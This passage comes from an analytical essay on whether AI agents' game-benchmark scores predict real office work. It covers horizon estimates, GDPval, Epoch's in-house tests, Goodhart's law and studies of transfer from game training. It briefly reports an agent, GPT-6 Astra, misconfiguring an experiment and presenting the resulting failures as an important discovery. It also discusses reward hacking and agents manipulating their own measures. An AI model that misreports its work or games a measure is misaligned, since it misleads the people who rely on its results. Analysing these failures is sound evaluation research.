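where t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest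 tasks in the set and left METR with little to mark the upper limit.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon is also less reliable than that figure suggests. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long, or 3 hours. The horizon for ordinary office work is probably even shorter, since agents do worse on METR's messier tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend using the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

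Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and someone who already knows it can be up to ten times as fast. Even if that accounts for a full factor of ten, the estimates are still three to four times too long. Employees may also give the models the tasks they find hardest themselves, which would make the models look worse. But METR's tasks are software work, and if scores on them overstate what agents do inside a software company, a Pokémon score is unlikely to be a precise guide to how agents would handle an office move.

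GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is closer to ordinary office work. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, and experts compare the model's document or spreadsheet with one made by a person in the job. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports two criticisms from the research firm SemiAnalysis: each prompt supplies every detail the model needs, although finding those details is a large part of most jobs, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. That disagreement limits how accurately any test can predict GDPval results, since a different expert might have reversed the verdict. OpenAI now has a second version based on longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but the test is internal,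 so outsiders can't run it themselves and compare the results with game scores.

SemiAnalysis built its GDPx test from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. In one, the agent has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company, as a junior associate would. When the test came out in November 2026, the best model passed 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) later ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but called it bad at software engineering, though OpenAI advertises the model's cleaner code. A game score could therefore predict performance in one kind of work but not in another, and a single correlation with "real work" would not show the difference.

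The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had already paid professionals to complete, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the rise isn't due to the models alone.

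Fable 5 also did much better than GPT-5.5 on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, though with a looser limit on actions. We would expect this if game scores predicted performance elsewhere, but two tests will rank two models in the same order half the time by chance. In Earthborne Rangers, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took the same amount of damage per round. If the index contains 240 projects, as a reader's comment on an Epoch article states, these two models differ by five projects on it, which could also be luck.

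### Epoch's own office

Epoch AI tests the same generation of models on games and on its own staff's work. For the work test, it gave six leading models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, drafting a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

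Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier standards, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one task, Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics.

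The test is also harder than Epoch's work as a whole. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model masters it will always make models seem to fall short. Still, newer models did not meet the standard on the tasks that remained. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November, including the two with the highest ECI scores. High scores on ordinary benchmarks therefore don't guarantee acceptable work either, so this limitation isn't unique to games.

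Game results for the same generation look much better. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and won 98% of its runs of the card game Slay the Spire in Epoch's test. Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model that does well in this game may be better prepared for computer work, because the game requires it to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help.

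But the 98% was at the game's base difficulty. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The same agent can look nearly perfect or quite weak, depending on the difficulty the testers choose. A buyer who wanted to use a win rate to estimate the chance of finishing the office move would first have to choose between the two numbers.

Neither setting is ideal for comparing models. The best models win over 90% of their runs at base difficulty, while at the hardest setting only Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which won 20%, won more than a few. When most scores are bunched near the top or bottom, they can't correlate strongly with other measures. A setting where the models' win rates ranged from 20% to 80% would be more informative.

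### The study nobody has done

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the same agents' game scores, question scores and results at real work to see whether game scores improve predictions of that work. The claim that a long game reveals how well an agent would do long, complex work therefore hasn't been tested directly. It may still be true, since failures seen in games, such as acting for hours on a wrong guess, could also ruin an office project. But we don't know whether agents that avoid these failures in games also avoid them at work more reliably than their question scores would suggest.

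Epoch is in the best position to find out, but six models are far too few. Even if game and work scores had a correlation of 0.8 across six models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98. A study would need roughly 70 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one in the invented example above, from 36% to 43% of the variation explained. If each agent did Epoch's 11 tasks, someone would have to grade 770 pieces of professional work. Researchers could reach 70 agents by combining the same models with different harnesses, but those agents would be far from independent.

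Under30CEO recommends a cheaper approach, in which a company collects five real tasks from its business, gives each vendor the same messy files a new employee would get, and marks the results by its own standards. This avoids using a proxy, but five tasks are too few to establish much about reliability. An agent that succeeds at only 55% of such tasks in the long run still has about a 5% chance of passing all five.

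## Goodhart's law and its four forms

If someone ran that study and found a strong correlation between agents' game scores and their performance at office work, developers who read it would have a new reason to raise their agents' game scores. By Goodhart's law, the correlation might then not hold for the next agents they built.

### From monetary policy to exam results

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to help control inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

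The Reserve Bank of Australia held a conference in Sydney that July and published the papers in 1976. Goodhart's paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", contains the first reference to the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant this as a throwaway joke based on limited observation and never expected people to use it seriously.

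The banks had picked whichever relationship looked most stable, and a relationship can look stable partly by luck, so some of the breakdown might have happened even if nobody had reacted to the targets. But Goodhart also describes such reactions. A target gives people a reason to change their behavior, and the authorities who set it often want to show they have met it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar statement about social statistics at around the same time. He wrote that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort what it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably came first.

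In one of Campbell's examples, contractors in Texarkana tutored children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much the children's test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the scores became the goal. He also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the city's election results, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few safeguards and few consequences. An obscure board game may be a useful test of AI agents for a similar reason, since little depends on the score.

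The familiar wording came later, in 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, which is about the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She drew on a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin from the year before. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, Strathern's sentence was about examination performance.

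A Substack post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that Strathern's version can't be right as it stands. Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand, so he can hardly have opposed all targets. The number of smallpox cases also remains a good measure of smallpox when a vaccination program aims to reduce that number. A reader replied that officials only know the number of reported cases, which they could reduce by testing less.

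The reader is right about smallpox, but the post makes a useful distinction between measuring what one cares about and measuring a proxy for it. Someone who only wants a program that can finish Pokémon loses nothing when developers try to build one. The buyer with the office move might lose something, because that buyer is using the game as a proxy.

### Picking the best of 25

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising for a proxy can break its link with the goal. In the regressional form, someone selects on a noisy score and so selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose a developer makes 25 equally promising versions of an agent, lets each play a game once and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky in that game.

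In the simplest model, the score is

S = A + N,

where A is ability and N is luck. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The expected ability of an agent with score s is then

E[A | S = s] = s × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(N)) = s/2.

On average, the highest of 25 values from a normal distribution is about 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.97 × 1.41, or about 2.8, and the winner's expected ability is half that, about 1.4.

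A buyer who took the score at face value would overestimate the agent's ability by a factor of two. Choosing by the noisy score still gave about 70% of the possible benefit, since a version chosen at random would have an expected ability of 0 and a perfect test would have found one with about 1.97. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the buyer only has to halve the score, although in practice few buyers know how noisy a game is.

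With less noise, the winner tends to be better and its score is closer to its true ability. If each version plays four times and the developer averages the results, the variance of the luck falls from 1 to 0.25. The winner's expected score is then 2.2 and its expected ability 1.8. The developer can instead have only the winner play again and ignore its first score, which takes fewer runs. The second score will average 1.4, the winner's expected ability, because good luck in the first run doesn't carry over to the second.

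Replaying the game removes only the luck that changes from run to run. A version that happens to have memorized the game's maps will have that advantage in every run, and the developer would need to test it on a different game to detect this.

### When a few errors are enormous

When noise is normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that an extremely high score nearly always requires some ability. Suppose one version in 100 also triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its ability. The table gives the winner's expected ability with and without the bug.

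| Versions tried | Winner's ability without the bug | Chance that at least one version finds the bug | Winner's ability with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.4 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | Over 99.9% | 1.1 |

Without the bug, trying more versions always finds a better agent. With it, a developer who tries 100 versions ends up with a worse agent than one who tries 25, because often only one of the 100 has found the bug, and it scores highest however badly it plays. Among 1,000 versions, about ten have found the bug, and ability helps determine which of them scores highest. But if there were always a rarer bug worth even more points, ability might never matter again.

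Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and the selection keeps only cases in which U is at least t. If V and X are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then

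E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Extremely strict selection then does no better than choosing at random. But if very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The same selection method can therefore be very useful or useless, depending on how often huge errors occur.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but that doesn't settle the question for games. The researchers point out that a limit on the reward prevents the worst outcome. Many game scores have such a limit, since an agent can't complete more than 100% of a game, but an agent could still get the full 100% from a bug that skips straight to the ending. The proofs about selection also assume that error and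 true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say does not seem true in practice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. Their rough limit is the top fraction

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal among all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, it could be counterproductive to be any more selective than keeping roughly the top half. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. To keep just the best of 25 versions, the correlation would have to be about 0.9992. In the example with normal noise, the correlation between score and ability was only 0.71, yet picking the best of 25 worked well. A buyer who knows the correlation but not the shape of the errors therefore can't tell how far to trust the top score.

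### Unusual scores, interventions and rivals

The extremal form occurs when a relationship holds for ordinary scores but fails for unusual ones. *Embedded Agency* relates this to the difference between estimating a value between known points and estimating one far beyond them. Even the fastest model in the SpeedrunBench tests was far slower than the human record. Among agents this slow, a faster one probably wanders less and plans better, which could also help in an office. An agent trying to beat the record might have to save time with precisely timed button presses, which are no use for moving an office.

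Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. In a second kind of extremal failure, the relationship stays the same but the observer has simplified it too much. For example, someone might fit a straight line to the results of agents with up to three badges and extend it to agents with eight, although the benefit for office work levels off after four.

In the causal form, an intervention changes the relationship between the score and the ability. Picking one of 25 finished agents can't do this, because it leaves the agents as they were. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention, all of which are possible with Pokémon:

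- The developer can set the score directly, for instance by starting from a saved game with three badges already won. This is like a teacher who changes a student's grades.
- The developer can intervene between the ability and the score. Good planning normally leads to shorter routes, which lead to better scores. If a pathfinder supplies short routes to every agent, the score no longer shows which agents can plan.
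- The developer can change a shared cause. Better note-keeping may help an agent both in Pokémon and in an office. But once every agent keeps good notes, the remaining differences in their Pokémon scores have other causes and may be less informative about office work.

In the last case, the correlation falls even though the agents have improved at both tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect with a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may then be less closely related, but the students are not necessarily worse off.

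*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a causal failure outside games. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a program that learns to score answers may reward length. A language model that is then optimised for those scores will write longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial form, another party has different aims from the buyer. If the buyer announces that the contract will go to the agent with the highest Pokémon score, a vendor may train its agent for Pokémon alone, or run the game 25 times and report only the best result. The vendor can exploit any of the other three forms to raise its score. When the buyer's own incentive causes the problem, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding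 cobras to collect it.

The adversarial form comes closest to Goodhart's own explanation, in which people adjust their behavior to a target, but Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The adversary could also be the agent itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but entirely plausible for later systems.

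### Other reasons a score can mislead

A score can mislead even if nobody has tried to raise it. Berliner's chess position was a poor test of strategy from the beginning, because brute-force search could solve it without any special preparation.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats contamination as an extreme case of the problem behind Goodhart's law, because a model that has already seen the test doesn't have to adapt to anything new. This description fits Texarkana well, because the contractors taught the answers on purpose, but it fits Pokémon less well. Fans wrote walkthroughs long before anyone tested a language model on the game, and developers could easily have collected them with the rest of the web without thinking about a Pokémon score.

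El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, with performance on the training data as the proxy and performance on new data as the goal. Developers can detect it by testing an agent on games kept out of training. But an agent could play all of those games well and still be no better at organizing an office move. Its training would then have made game scores a worse guide to office work, even though it had not overfitted to particular games.

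Saturation means that scores have bunched near the top of the scale, as they have at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire. It can reflect real progress. A harder setting can fix saturation, but it would not correct a score that an agent earned by using a pathfinder.

In reward hacking, an agent earns its reward without doing what the designer intended. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that was supposed to learn a racing video game but got a high score without completing the course. An agent can also make a game less useful as a proxy while playing as intended. OpenAI Five, for example, won its Dota 2 matches fairly, but its skill came from an enormous amount of practice at that one game.

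### How large the loss is

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much less useful a measure becomes once it is a target, and optimising for a proxy sometimes also improves what it stands for. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the proxy gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy remains correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
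| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The example with 25 versions and normal noise belongs in the benign row. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend it to cases in which the goal and the error are related. If the goal has variance a, the error has a smaller variance b, and their covariance is c, then selecting only cases in which the proxy exceeds a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

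m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This keeps growing with m. If c is zero and the variances are nearly equal, it is about m/2, as in the earlier example. The correlation vanishes because the remaining candidates all have nearly the same score, and the small differences between them are mostly luck. A low correlation among the leaders therefore doesn't prove that their developers wasted their time, since the ten best agents on a leaderboard could be in almost random order and still all be much better than last year's ten.

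Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of the strong outcome, in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The equivalent in a game would be an agent whose developers had sacrificed everything else for one very high-scoring exploit. Stricter selection would be more likely to pick such an agent.

Benign outcomes also seem to occur in practice. Newer image-recognition models did better than older ones on the rebuilt ImageNet test, despite years of tuning to the original, and the memory system that Anthropic developed partly by using Pokémon can help with other long tasks. Only experiments can establish how often training on a game brings such benefits.

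Even when training on a game improves an agent's real ability, it can make the score a worse guide for buyers. Suppose a developer trains an agent on Pokémon and its score rises from 50 to 60, while its ability, measured on the same scale, rises from 50 to 54. A competitor's agent, which has had no such training, has a score and an ability of 57. A buyer who goes by the scores will now choose the first agent, although the second is more capable.

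## Whether training on games improves anything else

How misleading a game score becomes after training depends on the ratio of two gains:

τ = ΔA / ΔS,

where ΔS is the rise in the game score and ΔA is the rise in ability, measured on the same scale. For the agent whose Pokémon score rose by 10 points and whose ability rose by 4, τ is 0.4, and the score overstates its ability by (1 − τ)ΔS, or 6 points. If τ were 1, the score would mean as much as it did before. If it were 0, the whole gain would be misleading, and if it were negative, the agent would have got worse at work while its score rose. Only experiments can supply the value of τ.

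τ is zero for a specialist system such as Deep Blue or the networks that won the PokéAgent race. But a language model uses the same network to play games and write e-mails, so training it on games can also make it better or worse at other tasks.

### Sokoban and an online shop

*LMGAME-BENCH* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with about 7 billion parameters, on a simple version of Sokoban. The model had ten moves to push one box to its target on a six-by-six board. The paper also trained a second copy on a tiny version of Tetris. It then tested both copies on four tasks that neither had practiced: rearranging three numbered blocks (Blocksworld), finding and buying a product that fits a request in a simulated online store (WebShop), solving math problems (GSM8K), and writing database queries (BIRD).

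| Test (% solved) | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, written as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn in two dimensions | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
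| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Most of the tests had 256 tasks, so the change in mathematics after Sokoban training is about one problem. The model solved about 19 fewer database tasks, a drop just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. It solved about 31 more shopping tasks, which is well beyond what chance would likely produce.

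Sokoban training helped with Blocksworld only when the model saw the blocks as a list or a drawing, not when it read about them in sentences. The puzzles are the same in all three versions, and the model still failed about a third of those written in sentences, so a general ability to plan should have helped there too. Since the model saw Sokoban as a grid of symbols, it may have become better at reading such layouts.

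The study had some useful controls. The researchers used the same prompts before and after training, and they chose which saved version of the model to test by its results on the training game, not on the outside tasks. They also trained a copy on GSM8K alone, which improved little or not at all at Blocksworld and the games. This is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. But this copy had not been trained on the required answer format, in which the model writes its thoughts and then its actions between special markers. The researchers also left WebShop out of this comparison and reported no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary.

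The results depend heavily on the answer format. When the untrained model gave its actions directly, without writing its thoughts first, it succeeded on 37.9% of WebShop tasks, about twice the Sokoban-trained model's 19.1%. Even on Sokoban, the untrained model solved 21.1% of puzzles by answering directly, close to the trained model's 24.2%. A copy trained without written thoughts and tested the same way reached 43.8% on WebShop, but that is only 15 more tasks than the untrained model completed, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain on drawn Blocksworld puzzles is more convincing, because the untrained model solved no more than 12.8% of them in either format.

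### The same game with other models

Two studies from 2026 also trained models on Sokoban and tested them on WebShop. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated each experiment three times. Sokoban training cut the model's success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. The model had scored close to zero on WebShop before a short course of training on it, so Sokoban training may have overwritten a newly learned skill. A version that had first studied examples of several tasks, including WebShop, fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%.

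Training on more realistic tasks also lowered scores on other tasks. After training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the first version of the model scored 15.2% on WebShop. Training on WebShop cut its success at ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%, while training on Sokoban cut it only to 20.5%. The researchers suspect that the realism of a training task matters less than how much information the model has to read at each step and how long a plan it needs. They tested the effect of the amount of information by adding irrelevant details to the Sokoban descriptions. After training with these details, the model scored 24.8% on WebShop, compared with 15.0% after training without them, but this was still below its score before any of this training.

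In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car. Four existing training methods raised the model's average success in these games from 16.6% to between 42% and 45%. Its average across ALFWorld and WebShop was 24.5% before training and between 22.4% and 24.7% after, so by this measure τ was about zero or slightly negative.

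Their own method did better. Ordinary training rewards the model only for winning, so it can't tell which moves helped. Wang and colleagues added a solver, a conventional program that calculates N(s), the least work needed to win from position s. Each move then earns a score of

N(sₜ) − N(sₜ₊₁),

which is 1 for the best move, 0 for a wasted one and negative for one that makes the puzzle harder. Success in the games rose to 62.1%, and the outside average rose to 30.3%. A gain of 45.5 points in the games thus came with a gain of 5.8 points elsewhere, a ratio of about 0.13, although a point on one test isn't really worth the same as a point on another.

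The Rush Hour solver is even more specialized than Deep Blue. It is a precomputed table of the distance to a win from every position, so it can guide perfect play but can't do anything else. Yet a language model trained with its help went from 30.2% to 41.4% on ALFWorld. High scores in the same game can therefore come with useful transfer to other tasks or none, depending on the kind of system and how it learned.

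| Model and conditions | WebShop before Sokoban training | WebShop after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes thoughts first (*LMGAME-BENCH*) | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answers directly (*LMGAME-BENCH*) | 37.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, briefly trained on WebShop (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*) | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, studied examples first (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*) | 38.3% | 34.0% |
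| Qwen3-4B, existing methods (Wang and colleagues) | 18.8% | 17.2% to 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with a solver (Wang and colleagues) | 18.8% | 23.2% |

Across studies, the effect of Sokoban training on scores in one simulated shop ranges from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 12. The studies set up their tasks differently, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but a developer can't assume that training on Sokoban will make an agent better at shopping.

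### From games to exam questions

Other studies found larger gains, but on question tests, which are less like long office work. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game against copies of themselves, then gave them eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Average before | Average after |
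|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mainly text prediction | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mainly text prediction | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Mainly text prediction | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The models that had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Developers' usual training may therefore already provide much of the benefit. For the smallest Qwen model, imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the average to 39.7%, an increase more than half as large as the one from self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not work, so the model needed more than practice at producing moves. A copy given the same amount of training on ordinary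 mathematics problems would have been a more informative comparison.

The researchers used another language model to look for habits that carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with games teaching useful methods, but they don't establish that the methods caused the higher scores. In a version without an adjustment for the two players' different roles, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Much of the score evidently depends on reasoning at length.

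In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on 36,000 positions from the video game Snake. The model had to name the best and worst next move in each position, so it never had to carry out a long plan. Its average score rose from 47.7% to 49.4% on mathematics questions with pictures, from 44.8% to 55.0% on geometry, and from 54.9% to 82.6% on questions about scenes of simple 3D objects.

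Training with random moves in place of the correct ones barely changed the average across these three areas, from 49.1% to 49.4%, while proper training raised it to 62.3%, so the feedback had to be correct. It didn't have to come from a game, however. On the questions about 3D scenes, six other models trained from the same starting point, mostly on mathematics and other reasoning problems, scored between 65% and 83%. The prompts for Snake also contained mathematical advice, such as how to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without that advice, the model scored 48.0% in mathematics, almost the same as before training.

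### Larger agents and mixed training

Some developers train agents on games and computer use together, which is closer to what a company would buy. UI-TARS-2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time, operates computers by looking at the screen. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), its developers made several copies of one starting model, trained them separately on web browsing, general computer tasks and browser games, and then took a weighted average of the copies' parameters:

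θ_merged = Σ αₖθₖ, with Σ αₖ = 1.

After reinforcement learning, the model's average score on 15 games rose from 44% to 60% of the human level. Its score rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on a test of desktop tasks and from 64.6% to 73.3% on a test of phone tasks. The report attributes the desktop and phone gains to practice on browser tasks, and we can't tell from these scores whether the games also helped. The developers could find out by setting the weight of the game-trained copy to zero and rerunning the desktop and phone tests.

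*Game-TARS* (2025) describes agents trained on more than 500 games. The main versions, built on Seed-VL-1.5, also learned from records of programming, research and computer use. A smaller version, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained only on games. The planned tests cover new tasks in Minecraft, unfamiliar web games and two 3D simulators, so they measure transfer to other games and simulations rather than to office work.

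During training, the developers noticed that the model pressed keys out of habit. It might press the space bar to jump even when the instructions named a different key. They randomly reassigned the keys and stated the new ones in the instructions, so the model had to read them. An agent with this habit could score well in familiar games while learning to ignore instructions, which would be a serious fault in office work.

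Training can improve results on other tests when the tasks are similar. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code, after reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks, improved on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points. Some of the gains appeared in harnesses it had never trained with. The 20-point gain was only a rise from 1 to 5 tasks out of 20, but improvement on all six is less likely to be luck. In the cases the researchers read, the trained model was better at following the full specification, testing its work and preserving features that already worked. An office agent could use the same habits, but the model learned them from programming. Sokoban has no specification, so it gives a model no practice in following one.

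### What the training may be changing

If a game teaches a new planning skill, the benefit should appear wherever a task needs a plan, and better prompts alone shouldn't give the untrained model the same benefit. In Blocksworld, better prompts didn't match the benefit with drawings, but the benefit didn't appear with sentences. Wang and colleagues' solver may have taught something closer to general planning, since it helped with both chores and shopping.

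Better habits of format and persistence would explain most of the WebShop gain in *LMGAME-BENCH*, because changing the instructions helped more than the training did. Such habits can still be valuable, since an agent that stops repeating failed actions will do better at organizing an office move, whether or not it plans better. But if a prompt or a harness can supply the same habits, the buyer doesn't need an agent trained on games.

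A third possibility is that reinforcement learning of almost any kind draws out ability the model already has, much as almost any new activity might produce the benefits of chess lessons. This fits the large gains that less-trained models made in *SPIRAL* and the success of the mathematics-trained models on 3D scenes. It can't be the whole explanation, because training on Snake with random feedback produced almost no improvement, and training on GSM8K did little to improve performance on Blocksworld.

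The gains most likely come from a mixture of better habits, existing ability that training drew out, and some real skill at grid puzzles. If so, leading models probably have less to gain from simple games, because their developers have already trained them heavily on reasoning and programming. The reasoning-trained model in *SPIRAL* gained only 1.4 points, which supports this. But those games were short, and long games might still teach a leading model to keep notes or abandon a bad plan.

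### An experiment for frontier models

A developer could settle much of this by making copies of one leading model and giving each a different kind of further training:

- long games, with correct rewards
- the same games, with rewards shuffled at random
- programming or mathematics, with the same amount of computing
- no training, but the best prompts and harness that the team can find

Graders would then mark a large set of realistic office projects without knowing which copy did the work. The developer would also test the copies on games they hadn't practiced and in several harnesses. If the copy trained on games did better at office work than all the others, it would have learned something from the games that other training and better prompts did not provide. *GlyphBench* (2026) already uses part of this design on a smaller scale. It trains models on a variety of text games with a fixed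 amount of interaction and tests them on reasoning problems kept out of training.

The developer would need about 385 projects for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, or about 1,560 to detect a rise to 55%. Giving every copy the same projects would reduce these numbers. The developer would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, since two runs of the same training can turn out differently.

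The developer should also test the copies at several points during training. An agent might learn early on to keep better notes, which helps everywhere, and later learn only the best route through a particular cave. In that case τ would start high and fall towards zero, and a buyer could infer more from the first few points of improvement in the game than from the last few.

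## How public game benchmarks become targets

A developer can raise an agent's score in a public game without making the agent better at anything else. The developer can train it on the game, repair the harness after each failure, publish only the best of many runs, let the agent collect points in a way the designers never intended, or report results from a different game that the agent plays better. Each practice can weaken the link between score and ability in one or more of the four ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe. For the buyer with the office move, it matters whether these practices raise every agent's score by a similar amount or put the wrong agent first.

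### Training on the game or a close copy

Developers often search their training data for test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Searching only for identical text misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. Games are even harder to check. A version of Pokémon Red with redrawn characters and renamed towns would share every route and puzzle with the original but very little text.

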